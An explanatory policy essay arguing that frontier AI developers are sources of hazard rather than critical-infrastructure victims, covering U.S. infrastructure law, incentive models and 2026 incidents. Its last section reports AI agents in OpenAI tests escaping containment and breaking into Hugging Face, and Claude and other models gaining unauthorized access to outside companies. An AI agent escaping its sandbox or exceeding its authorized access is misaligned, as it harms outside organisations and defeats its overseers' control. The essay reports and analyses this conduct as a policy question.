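# Frontier AI developers as sources of hazard rather than victims needing protection

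## What does critical infrastructure protection assume about the companies it protects?

Critical infrastructure protection is the part of American security policy in which the federal government helps the owners of power grids, pipelines, banks, telephone networks and similar systems keep them working. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and the policy treats them mostly as possible targets to be defended. Whether this approach suits frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends on what it assumes about the companies it protects.

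Critical infrastructure protection policy dates from the late 1990s. It relies mainly on cooperative defense through voluntary information sharing, joint planning and government help, and compels companies to do little. Its terms come from one short statute, while a series of presidential directives set up its institutions and procedures.

### What the definition asks

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety. Congress wrote this definition six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An official who applies it asks what the country would lose without an asset, not what harm the asset does while it runs. A power station qualifies because hospitals and water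 pumps stop without it. A factory that routinely poisons a river would qualify only if the country could not do without its product.

The same section sets the goal that any disruption be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect", to be achieved through partnership between government and business. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this way of thinking to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, when Allied planners searched for the industrial sites whose loss would cripple the enemy's war economy. In the 1990s, American policymakers asked which parts of their own country's industry were similarly critical.

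An accident in Michigan shows how the test works without an attack. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station owned by the utility Consumers Energy. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers halted production. Although the fire started at the company's own plant, it became a critical infrastructure issue because the gas might stop flowing.

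Later official wording is somewhat wider. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security, listed 55 "national critical functions" and defined them by the effect of their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". A 2024 presidential memorandum uses the phrase "disruption or malfunction". A system that malfunctions can do damage while it is still running, so these phrases leave more room for harm that an asset causes. But both still concern what happens when a function the country depends on goes wrong, so they do not easily cover a system that works as its owner intends and injures outsiders.

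### From Directive 63 to Memorandum 22, and after

President Clinton's 1998 Presidential Decision Directive 63 set the pattern by telling federal agencies to work with companies to eliminate significant vulnerabilities to physical and cyber attack within five years, and to avoid new regulation as far as feasible. In 2000, a commission reported to Congress that the new industry centers for sharing information were "still embryonic" and that no national strategy existed.

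Infrastructure protection became more urgent and better funded after the 2001 attacks. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 with broad responsibilities but relatively few regulatory powers, and President George W. Bush's 2003 directive focused on "deliberate efforts to destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure. After Hurricane Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans in 2005, policy gradually shifted from guarding listed assets to keeping services running under any kind of stress. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 made this "all-hazards" approach official in 2013.

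President Biden replaced that directive in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22, which made the director of CISA the national coordinator and required a list of "systemically important entities", organizations whose failure would cause cascading national damage. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* page cites hacking by foreign states, advances in technology such as AI, and the shift from counterterrorism to strategic competition as reasons for the change.

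The status of Memorandum 22 is less clear. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which moved responsibility toward state and local governments and gave the National Security Advisor 180 days to review the memorandum and recommend changes. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no public result of that review. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) says the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and calls for a "risk-informed" one. The executive order had drawn the same contrast without explaining in detail how the two approaches differ. The sixteen sectors were still in place in August 2026, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, so the review has not yet changed the basic structure.

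### Sectors, lead agencies and sharing centers

The government sorts critical infrastructure into these sectors and gives each one a lead agency, officially called a "sector risk management agency". The Department of Homeland Security, mostly through CISA, leads half of the sectors alone and shares the lead on two more.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
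| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

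A lead agency is generally a partner to its sector and only sometimes its regulator. Agencies that do both typically keep the two roles separate. Each sector has had a council of government bodies and a matching council of companies and trade associations, which the companies run themselves. From 2006 the two sides could meet privately under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which exempted them from certain federal rules on open meetings. According to the think tank FDD (2026), the purpose was to let companies speak candidly about cyber risks.

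The department abolished that arrangement in March 2025. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, took over its functions in July 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). Matt Hayden, a former senior official at the department, told CyberScoop that the new scheme lets the director of CISA add single companies to existing sectors. The director could therefore add a frontier developer without a new sector for AI.

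Information Sharing and Analysis Centers operate alongside the councils. Each usually serves one industry, and they collect warnings about threats, circulate them to members and run exercises. Their national council listed 24 centers in July 2025. The centers depend on members finding participation worth the effort. The food industry's center opened in 2002, closed in 2008 for lack of active users, and did not return under its old name until 2023.

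The sectors are very broad. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an analysis from early 2024, found perfume and bookbinding in the government's profile of the chemical sector, and casinos, hotels and some 2.1 million office buildings and shops under commercial facilities. It argues that officials created the categories for sharing information, where breadth does little harm, and never meant them to determine whom to regulate. On this reading, a company's membership in a sector reveals little about how dangerous, or even how important, it is.

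### How a sector gets in, and what it receives

In a report that Congress required in 2021, CISA proposed a framework for deciding whether an industry should become a new sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, part of the group's campaign to have AI designated, gives its four tests:

1. The industry forms a coherent group, whose assets, systems or networks serve shared functions for government, the economy or society at large.
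2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
3. Existing regulation, policy and governance do not adequately manage risks across the sector.
4. The sector would gain meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

The test of disruption follows the same logic as the statute. The test of existing governance could in principle cover dangers that an industry creates for others, since "risks across the sector" need not mean risks to the sector. But the remedy offered is coordination, and the last test is whether the industry itself would benefit.

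Designation, the government's decision to treat a sector or company as critical infrastructure, brings help and priority. According to CyberScoop, the benefits include tailored threat intelligence in real time, incident response, help keeping operations running, cybersecurity software and access to federal monitoring systems, often for free. CISA has also offered operators vulnerability scans, intrusion monitoring and visits from security advisers. Federal sentencing guidelines provide for heavier penalties when a hacker significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.

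It is unclear how much the free services are worth at present. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In November 2026 the White House reported more than 200 additions to critical roles and expected over 400 more.

The companies have fewer duties, and the main one that applies across all sectors is still unfinished. A 2022 law orders CISA to make covered companies report serious cyber incidents, but in February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was still collecting comments on the rule it had proposed in April 2024.

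### Three assumptions

Critical infrastructure directives make most sense if their drafters believed that the attacker is outside the company, that the operator (the company that owns or runs the infrastructure) wants to be secure, and that it knows its own systems best. This is an inference, because no directive sets out a general view of the companies it covers.

The easiest assumption to find is that the threat comes from an outside attacker. Directive 63 dealt with attacks, and the 2003 directive with deliberate destruction. Memorandum 22 calls owners and operators "often our first line of defense against adversaries", in a passage that the security vendor Nozomi Networks quotes. CISA's October 2026 strategy also focuses on outside attackers. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency's acting director promises to remove "adversarial footholds" from infrastructure before anyone can use them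 as weapons.

This picture is less clear in the all-hazards years, when protection also covered storms, worn-out equipment and human error, which have no attacker behind them. But a storm still happens to the company, and planners care about even a company's own mistakes chiefly because they can interrupt service.

Two of the sectors, chemicals and nuclear power, consist largely of plants that can injure the people around them. The government did see these industries as sources of hazard, meaning parties whose own activity endangers others. The partnership model has existed alongside them for decades, but other agencies and laws have dealt with much of the danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces extensive safety rules, many of which date back to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the Congressional Research Service notes that officials mostly treat these rules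 as matters of industrial safety. CISA's own compulsory program for chemical plants, which Congress let lapse in July 2023, aimed to keep terrorists from exploiting the industry.

The belief that operators want to be secure is basically sensible. A pipeline company earns nothing while its pipeline is shut, so it has its own reasons to keep intruders out. If its interests align with the public's, government only needs to remove the obstacles to acting on them: missing information, distrust, and fear of legal trouble, against which Congress has provided some protections. The Congressional Research Service describes nearly the same premise behind the coordinating councils, that fewer obstacles to sharing information and more trust would make companies more willing to invest in the resilience of the whole system.

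The company's interests and the public's overlap only in part, however. When Michigan's gas supply was at risk, Consumers Energy paid for its own lost equipment and interrupted business, but it did not bear the carmakers' losses or the danger to people in unheated houses. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity an externality. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on prevention than the public would want. The government acknowledged this in its 2013 infrastructure plan, where it wrote of encouraging industry "to go beyond what is in their commercial interest".

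The assumption that operators know their systems best comes partly from experience. Under the partnership model, companies have ultimate responsibility for assessing and reducing the risks to their own assets, and the government's attempts to do this from outside went badly. Its national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had listed its light rail system as one asset, while New York had listed its subway stations individually. Several states said they lacked the expertise to model the consequences of a complex system failing.

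Operators' knowledge also has limits. Consumers Energy investigated its own fire and concluded that the equipment had been in good condition but that high winds had made a routine venting procedure hazardous in a way the company had not foreseen. A firm that knows its own plant well may also know little about who depends on it. This is partly why partnership appeals to companies, since it offers analysis of national risks that most of them could not produce themselves.

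### Doubts from before AI

The belief about the operator's motives drew criticism long before anyone proposed applying it to AI. A 2011 study summarized by the Congressional Research Service found that a company's own cost-benefit analysis mattered most in its decision to invest in reducing risk. Many operators also thought that government would, or should, cover the wider social costs if terrorists disrupted their facilities. An operator who expects this has even less reason to pay for prevention.

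A 2013 study of participation found strong, active communities in fewer than half of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. They were strongest where an industry had good trade associations and faced fairly specific threats that put each member company at risk. An academic survey of partnerships similarly concluded that collaboration suits cases where risks are "more privatized" and harms "more divisible and isolated". These findings suggest that the cooperative model works best when the company that must act is also the one that would be hurt.

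In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, said that operators may keep quiet about a weakness if they expect to have to pay for fixing it once others know. It added that some companies may benefit from a more resilient system without contributing to it. The OECD doubted that voluntary schemes give companies a strong enough incentive to invest sufficiently.

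None of this shows that partnership fails everywhere. State election officials warmly praised CISA's services in 2025, and the space industry founded a sharing center in 2019 without being a designated sector. But hardly anyone has measured the results. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the department did not systematically record whether companies improved their security after its surveys. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Critical Infrastructure* (2019) that CISA and its predecessors had no reliable data on whether partnerships lead companies to invest efficiently in national resilience, as opposed to their own. By 2023 the GAO had found only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, with procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked. Critics of partnership have a plausible mechanism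 and some survey evidence, and defenders can point to satisfied participants, but neither side has rigorously tested its case.

Oil and gas companies have been most active in voluntary standards and partnerships in heavily regulated segments, such as offshore drilling. The less regulated onshore business does not appear to have produced anything comparable. This does not prove that regulation makes companies cooperate, since offshore work may simply be riskier, but it is evidence against the idea that companies cooperate best when left alone.

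The government has moved some way toward the critics' position. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipelines for years but preferred voluntary standards until 2021, when a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. It then issued binding orders requiring operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator and hand over risk assessments. Memorandum 22 went further in principle. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it acknowledged that voluntary approaches had not worked well enough and that mandatory minimum requirements were necessary. Such mandates correct operators that spend too little on their own defense, but they still treat the danger as an attack on the pipeline by someone else.

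## What is the argument that frontier developers are sources of hazard?

The campaign to designate AI follows the pattern of the existing sectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants government to protect the AI sector "as a whole", because attackers could take AI systems offline or hide malicious code in them, and because no single company can defend against weaknesses that span multiple companies. On this view, a frontier developer is like Consumers Energy in that its failure would hurt the country and it needs help to avoid failing.

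The objection is that much of the danger from frontier AI comes from the developers' own work. A model may help a customer break into a hospital's network, or break into one by itself during a test, without anyone having attacked the developer. Better protection against attacks on the developer would not have helped the hospital in either case.

### The argument step by step

No single writer appears to have set out this argument from beginning to end. The following version is a reconstruction from authors who each defend a part of it, mostly without discussing critical infrastructure policy:

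1. Cooperative defense suits companies that would bear most of the loss if their protection failed.
2. Frontier developers create a danger whose cost would fall mostly on other people.
3. Government help and legal immunity do not make developers bear that cost.
4. So cooperation alone leaves developers taking too little care.

The conclusion also needs an assumption about motive, namely that a company's spending on safety roughly follows the losses it expects to suffer itself.

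The first premise comes from the older sectors, where partnership seems to have worked best when the company that had to act was also the one that would be hurt. This premise concerns only incentives and doesn't address the other reason for partnership, which is that companies know their own systems best. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulating frontier AI, but still assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Someone who accepts the whole argument that developers are sources of hazard can therefore still want government to work closely with them.

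Schuett and colleagues also state the second premise directly, arguing that frontier AI imposes costs on others, that some of these costs could exceed what developers can pay, and that without regulation the market will probably push developers to underinvest in safety. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimated $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and one estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks AI could contribute to disasters worse than either. A company worth $1 trillion could cover about 6 percent of the pandemic's cost, even if a court took everything it owned. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof" because it can't pay the full damages a court could order, so the threat of liability has no further effect once damages exceed its assets.

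Losses on that scale are so far hypothetical. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes catastrophic risk among the costs that AI shifts onto others, but it opens with the more ordinary examples of utility bills near data centers and the incomes of artists and writers. An Ohio utility told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Such costs fall on outsiders even when everything works as its owner intends, the situation that the legal definition of critical infrastructure handles worst. But they are much smaller than the disasters that make people worry about frontier developers in particular. The second premise therefore depends heavily on how likely serious accidents and misuse are, and most of the evidence on that dates only from the incidents of 2026 onward.

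The argument also depends on who counts as the cause. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility for one loss may be divided among the model's developer, the cloud provider, the business that customized and deployed an agent, and the user who gave it the task. When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal is the nearest cause, and American law does not always hold the supplier liable in such cases. Gun manufacturers, for example, are generally immune from liability for gun deaths.

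The premise requires only that the developer's decisions change how likely the harm is, not that the developer be the only cause. Those decisions clearly do, since the developer chooses what to train, how thoroughly to test it and whom to let use it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a frontier developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage critical systems. This fits the idea of the developer as a source of hazard better than a focus on the model alone, because how dangerous a model is depends partly on how the company runs it.

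A comparison with polluters illustrates the third premise. If the government warns a factory about saboteurs, the factory still discharges the same waste into the river. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) makes a version of this comparison when he suggests that states copy a Vermont law that makes companies pay for damage from climate change. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) comes closer to criticizing cooperation itself. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, writes that stiff financial penalties might do more than "voluntary convenings" to encourage better safeguards, and would keep AI companies from "socializing their costs".

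The polluter comparison also explains the worry about self-regulation. Developers already evaluate their own models, write their own policies for extreme risks and coordinate through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Schuett and colleagues class these efforts as self-regulation. They do not dismiss them, but they think policymakers should not rely on them. If cooperative defense adds government meetings and legal protection to these efforts but places no new duties on developers, the companies that create the risk still decide how much of it is acceptable.

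### Do developers care only about their own losses?

The assumption about motive is a simplification. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University write that AI companies have reasons to invest in the country's cyber defense, because it improves public relations and because the companies rely on the same software as everyone else. But Ji and Lohn think these reasons stop justifying the investment well before the nation is secure, since a company's incentive is to limit its own liability and embarrassment.

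Competition may weaken even a sincere wish to be careful. Friedman describes a race in which money and computing power spent on safety can't be spent on development, so a cautious company falls behind a less cautious one. His example is Elon Musk, who has said that he held back on AI because he feared its dangers, then concluded that it was coming whether he took part or not and decided to go as fast as possible. One executive's account of himself is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows how someone who takes the danger seriously can still end up speeding up.

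A bad accident might also hurt every developer by turning the public against AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares this possibility with the Three Mile Island accident and its effect on nuclear power. The shared risk would give developers a strong common interest in safety. But the article notes that purely self-interested developers would face a free-rider problem, because each company benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it spends anything to protect it.

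The market may not punish developers for dangerous products at all. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Surnow discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In Surnow's view, Anthropic provides both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main solution, and its valuation and the demand for its models rose after the release. The rise may only mean that customers like capable models. Still, a company has less reason to fear a danger it helped create if it can also sell the remedy.

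### A model of how much care a firm takes

A small calculation with invented numbers makes the link between losses and care more precise. Nobody appears to have measured the real values for any developer.

Suppose a firm spends x million dollars on care, and the probability of an accident is p = 0.10·e^(−x/10). The probability is 10 percent with no spending, and each further million lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does $1 billion of harm, and the firm bears a share s of it. This share includes everything the accident would cost the firm, such as damages, fines, repairs and lost customers.

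The firm minimizes its own expected cost, in millions of dollars:

x + 1000·s·p

The first million dollars of care lowers the probability of an accident by about one percentage point. This is worth about $10 million to society as a whole, but only 10·s million to the firm, so the firm spends nothing unless s is above 0.1. Above that level it keeps spending until the last million saves it exactly a million. Setting the derivative of its cost to zero gives:

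1 − 10·s·e^(−x/10) = 0, so x = 10·ln(10s) and p = 0.01/s

The risk of an accident is inversely proportional to s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. A firm with s = 0.9 resembles the ideal partner in cooperative defense, since nearly all the harm is its own. It spends $22.0 million on care and has a 1.1 percent chance of an accident. At s = 0.2, where most of the harm falls on others, the firm spends $6.9 million and has a 5 percent chance. If a liability shield cuts s from 0.2 to 0.1, the firm stops spending on care and the risk doubles to 10 percent.

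Adding the cost of care to the expected harm for everyone shows the waste. A firm that bore all the harm would bring the total to its minimum of about $33 million. At s = 0.2 the total is $57 million, and at s = 0.1 it is $100 million. The careless firm saves a few million dollars but adds many times that amount in expected harm to other people.

Cooperation can also make care more effective. Suppose companies and agencies pool what they know about accidents, so that each dollar spent on care is twice as effective and the probability becomes p = 0.10·e^(−x/5). The same steps give x = 5·ln(20s) and p = 0.005/s.

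| Share of harm the firm bears | Spending alone | Risk alone | Spending with shared knowledge | Risk with shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $22.0 million | 1.1% | $14.5 million | 0.56% |
| 0.2 | $6.9 million | 5% | $6.9 million | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | nothing | 10% | $3.5 million | 5% |

Sharing halves the risk in every row, so the firm that bears a fifth of the harm is still 4.5 times as likely to have an accident as the firm that bears nine-tenths.

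For the firm with s = 0.2, sharing lowers the total cost to society from $57 million to $32 million, slightly less than the cost under full responsibility without sharing. The model therefore gives no reason to withhold useful information from a firm because it has poor incentives. But the reduction in risk can disappear if companies will share only in return for legal protection. If that protection cuts s from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk is 5 percent, the same as it was without sharing or protection, and the firm spends half as much.

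Racing also raises risk by reducing spending on care. If each dollar a firm spends on care costs it another dollar by letting rivals get ahead, the firm with s = 0.2 spends nothing even without a shield, and its risk is 10 percent. Even for the firm with s = 0.9, risk doubles to 2.2 percent.

This simple model assumes that the firm knows its own odds of an accident, which is doubtful when the technology surprises even its developers, and that every accident is equally large. But s probably falls as the harm grows, because a company can pay only so much. A developer could bear nearly all the cost of a minor incident but almost none of the cost of a catastrophe. It might then guard against small failures, which it sees often and pays for, while neglecting rare and enormous ones.

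### Help with conditions

The model also shows that the third premise is too broad. The firm with s = 0.2 expects to pay about $16.9 million, made up of $6.9 million for care and $10 million for its share of the harm. If it were offered the shield that halves its share on the condition that it spend at least $14 million on care, it would accept, because its expected cost would fall to about $16.5 million. The risk would then fall from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent, whereas the same shield without the condition would double the original 5 percent risk.

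Larry Clinton, the president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes something of this sort. He also starts from an externality, but a positive one, because much of the benefit of a firm's security goes to its partners, its sector and the wider digital world, and the firm cannot charge them for it. He concludes that government should reward good security. One reward he proposes is protection from liability (a safe harbor) for AI developers and deployers that adopt recognized standards for security and for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Another is extending the protections of the 2015 information-sharing Act to information about AI threats and incidents.

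Clinton's externality, that safety benefits outsiders, is largely the same as the critics', that carelessness harms them. Paying a company to be careful and charging it for being careless can have the same effect on its decision, although taxpayers fund the first and the company pays for the second. In practice, the effect depends on whether anyone checks that the company is careful. If companies can earn protection with paperwork alone, the shield lowers s. The third premise therefore holds only for help and immunity that come without conditions, or with conditions that nobody can enforce.

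### Victims that endanger others

In the model, a utility-like firm is harmed by its own accidents, while a developer's accidents harm others. This distinction is less clear for real utilities. An intruder who gets into one company's network often uses it to reach another's, so a poorly secured utility also endangers other companies.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, used airlines to work out the economics of this problem. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag went through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the plane, and neither airport inspected it. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can therefore still lose a plane because another airline failed to screen a bag.

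In their numerical example, two airlines each decide whether to pay 185 for screening. Without it, an airline faces a 20 percent chance of a bomb from its own bags, which would cost it 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, which would lose the same amount. Each airline's expected cost depends on what the other does:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
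|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

Screening is worth its price only if the other airline screens too. Otherwise the airline pays 185 and still faces the danger from transferred bags. The situation is stable when both airlines screen and also when neither does, so they can get stuck not screening even though each would save 95 if both did. An appendix from the National Academies, based on later work by the same two economists, concludes that organizations generally underinvest in security, even from their own point of view.

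For these airlines, the share s from the earlier model is two-thirds, because an unscreened airline creates an expected loss of 200 for itself and 100 for the other. On a computer network the share can be much smaller, because one infected machine can reach all the others. With the same probabilities and a network of ten computers, an unprotected machine creates an expected loss of 200 for its owner and 900 for the owners of the other nine. Its owner therefore bears about 18 percent of the harm, which is less than the imaginary developer's share. Kunreuther and Heal also show that if nobody else on a network protects their computers, the incentive to protect one's own shrinks toward zero as the network grows.

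Good security can also harm others. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), stronger defenses at one company make an attack less likely to spread to others but encourage attackers to choose a different target. Since a company may harm outsiders with either weak or strong security, bearing only a small share of the harm does not distinguish frontier developers from ordinary operators.

One remaining difference is that each airline is a possible victim of the other, so both gain if both agree to screen bags. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could make screening a condition of membership, and that members could refuse bags from airlines outside it. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that organizations do cooperate in practice to protect themselves against shared risks. Cooperation works here because each member faces the risk and can help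 reduce it for the others.

Most people whom a frontier model could hurt would have no say in an agreement among developers. A hospital or a small business cannot threaten to be careless toward OpenAI in return, and the agreement would take its losses into account only if the developers chose to. Kunreuther and Heal note that enforced rules may be necessary where harm reaches beyond the parties that endanger one another. They give the example of building codes, since a collapsing building disrupts the lives of people other than its owners.

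### Software companies as an earlier case

Software vendors attracted this criticism before frontier developers did. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) says that markets impose "inadequate costs" on companies that sell vulnerable products, and often reward those companies. It says vendors ship software with known flaws or insecure settings and use their market power to disclaim all liability by contract, which leaves citizens to bear the consequences.

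The Biden administration proposed to work with Congress on a law that would shift liability onto software vendors that fail to take reasonable precautions. The law would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all responsibility, set higher standards of care for high-risk uses, and protect companies that develop and maintain their software securely. The idea was not new. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted that week, in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), that he had favored vendor liability since at least 2003.

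The same strategy also called for faster intelligence sharing with companies and closer joint operations against hackers. The administration apparently saw no contradiction in treating technology companies both as partners against attackers and as sources of risk through their products. This weakens any claim that government must choose one view of a company, but it supports the narrower claim that partnership against attackers does not address the risk from products.

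The announced shift in responsibility proved difficult to carry out. Surnow reports that the Biden administration did not pursue vendors consistently, and that SolarWinds escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. The defendant is more often the company that was attacked. After hackers broke into Change Healthcare, government bodies sued it for failing to protect consumers' data. The credit bureau Equifax settled a similar case in 2019 for at least $575 million. Courts and regulators were already holding these victims responsible for harm to others, while vendors further up the supply chain mostly paid nothing.

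There is a similar debate about whether to designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure. CSIS's *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won’t Enhance Security* accepts that much critical infrastructure relies on the cloud, but argues that the remedy should focus on dealings between providers and their users, such as contracts that make clear who is responsible for what. It does not treat the cloud companies' internal security as the main problem. Something similar may be true of AI, where the danger often arises when a customer uses a model.

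The hazard from frontier models goes beyond that of flawed software. A flaw in an accounting program does nothing until an attacker exploits it, and the usual victims are the vendor's own customers, who could in principle demand a better product. A frontier model can supply the skill an attacker needs, or do damage without any attacker if it acts on its own, and its victims may never have dealt with the developer.

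### A difference of degree, mostly

One way to separate victims from sources of hazard is to imagine a company with perfect defenses against intruders and ask how much danger to others would remain. A power company would no longer face a threat from hackers, although it could still have accidents. A software vendor would still be selling flawed products. No one could steal a frontier developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever copies them run it. But paying customers could still misuse the developer's models, and the models could still do things that nobody asked for.

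Frontier developers' incentives differ from those of other operators only in degree. Every networked company passes some of its risk to others, and a careless company on a large network may bear a smaller share of the harm than a developer does. Developers stand out more because the harm could be greater than they could ever pay for, and because many of the victims would have no dealings with them. Neither feature is unique to developers, since a chemical plant can have both.

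Security can do less about the hazards of a frontier developer than about those of a pipeline, and the difference is closer to one of kind than of degree. Securing a pipeline against hackers protects the company and the public from much the same event. Securing a frontier developer does this for the theft of model weights, but it does much less about misuse by customers or models that act on their own, because those dangers do not depend on anyone breaking in.

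## What harm has begun with frontier developers?

Calling developers sources of hazard requires evidence that the danger they create reaches other people. Most of that evidence dates from 2026 and concerns three kinds of harm. During developers' tests, models have broken into outside companies' systems. Attackers have used finished models against targets they chose themselves. And because models now find software flaws quickly, even organizations that have not been attacked must spend more on fixing their software.

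The developer's responsibility is clearest in the testing cases, where no customer or criminal was involved, but the known damage from those cases is small. The cost of fixing software is probably much larger, though it's harder to say how much of it developers caused.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents (models that carry out long series of actions on their own) were supposed to stay inside isolated computers, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses in its public products.

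Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system whose owner the company could not identify. By then, Hugging Face had removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and publicly admitted its role on July 21.

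It is unclear whether OpenAI would have found the break-in by itself, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out. The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's internal systems, so an investigation might eventually have led to Hugging Face. But by then Hugging Face had announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it, which presumably made the connection easier to spot.

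OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI's security team made repairs before the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings. House Democrats later cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

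The damage was fairly limited. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another AI cloud company. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

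Nobody seems to have put a reliable price on this work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the agents did. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July. The $100 million demand does not measure the company's loss. Delangue did not believe OpenAI had meant any harm, and TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that he had chosen not to sue.

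The incident also hurt OpenAI, which locked away the model most responsible, delayed training runs and spent more on monitoring. Its losses may well exceed Hugging Face's, in which case the incident is weak evidence that developers' accidents mainly harm others. It would fit the suspicion that a developer bears much of the loss from a small accident but little of the loss from a catastrophe. But OpenAI took these steps partly because Hugging Face caught the intruder and said so publicly. A less capable victim might never have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI would have had less reason to stop and make repairs.

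### Other tests that reached outsiders

Anthropic reviewed its own security tests only because OpenAI had admitted to an accident, and it found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, attributes these cases to an outside vendor that gave the models internet access they should not have had. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July, about three months after the earliest one.

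The Anthropic cases are less alarming in one respect, because the vendor's mistake meant Claude did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet. A correctly configured test would probably have prevented all three. But Anthropic chose the vendor and decided to test models that could break into real companies if something went wrong. The failure to prevent these cases is harder to excuse because prevention would apparently have been easy.

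*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) lists Google and Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose models carried out hacks in the second half of 2026. The Google and Meta cases arose at Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests on AI models. Since developers share contractors, one contractor's weak controls could expose outsiders to several companies' models.

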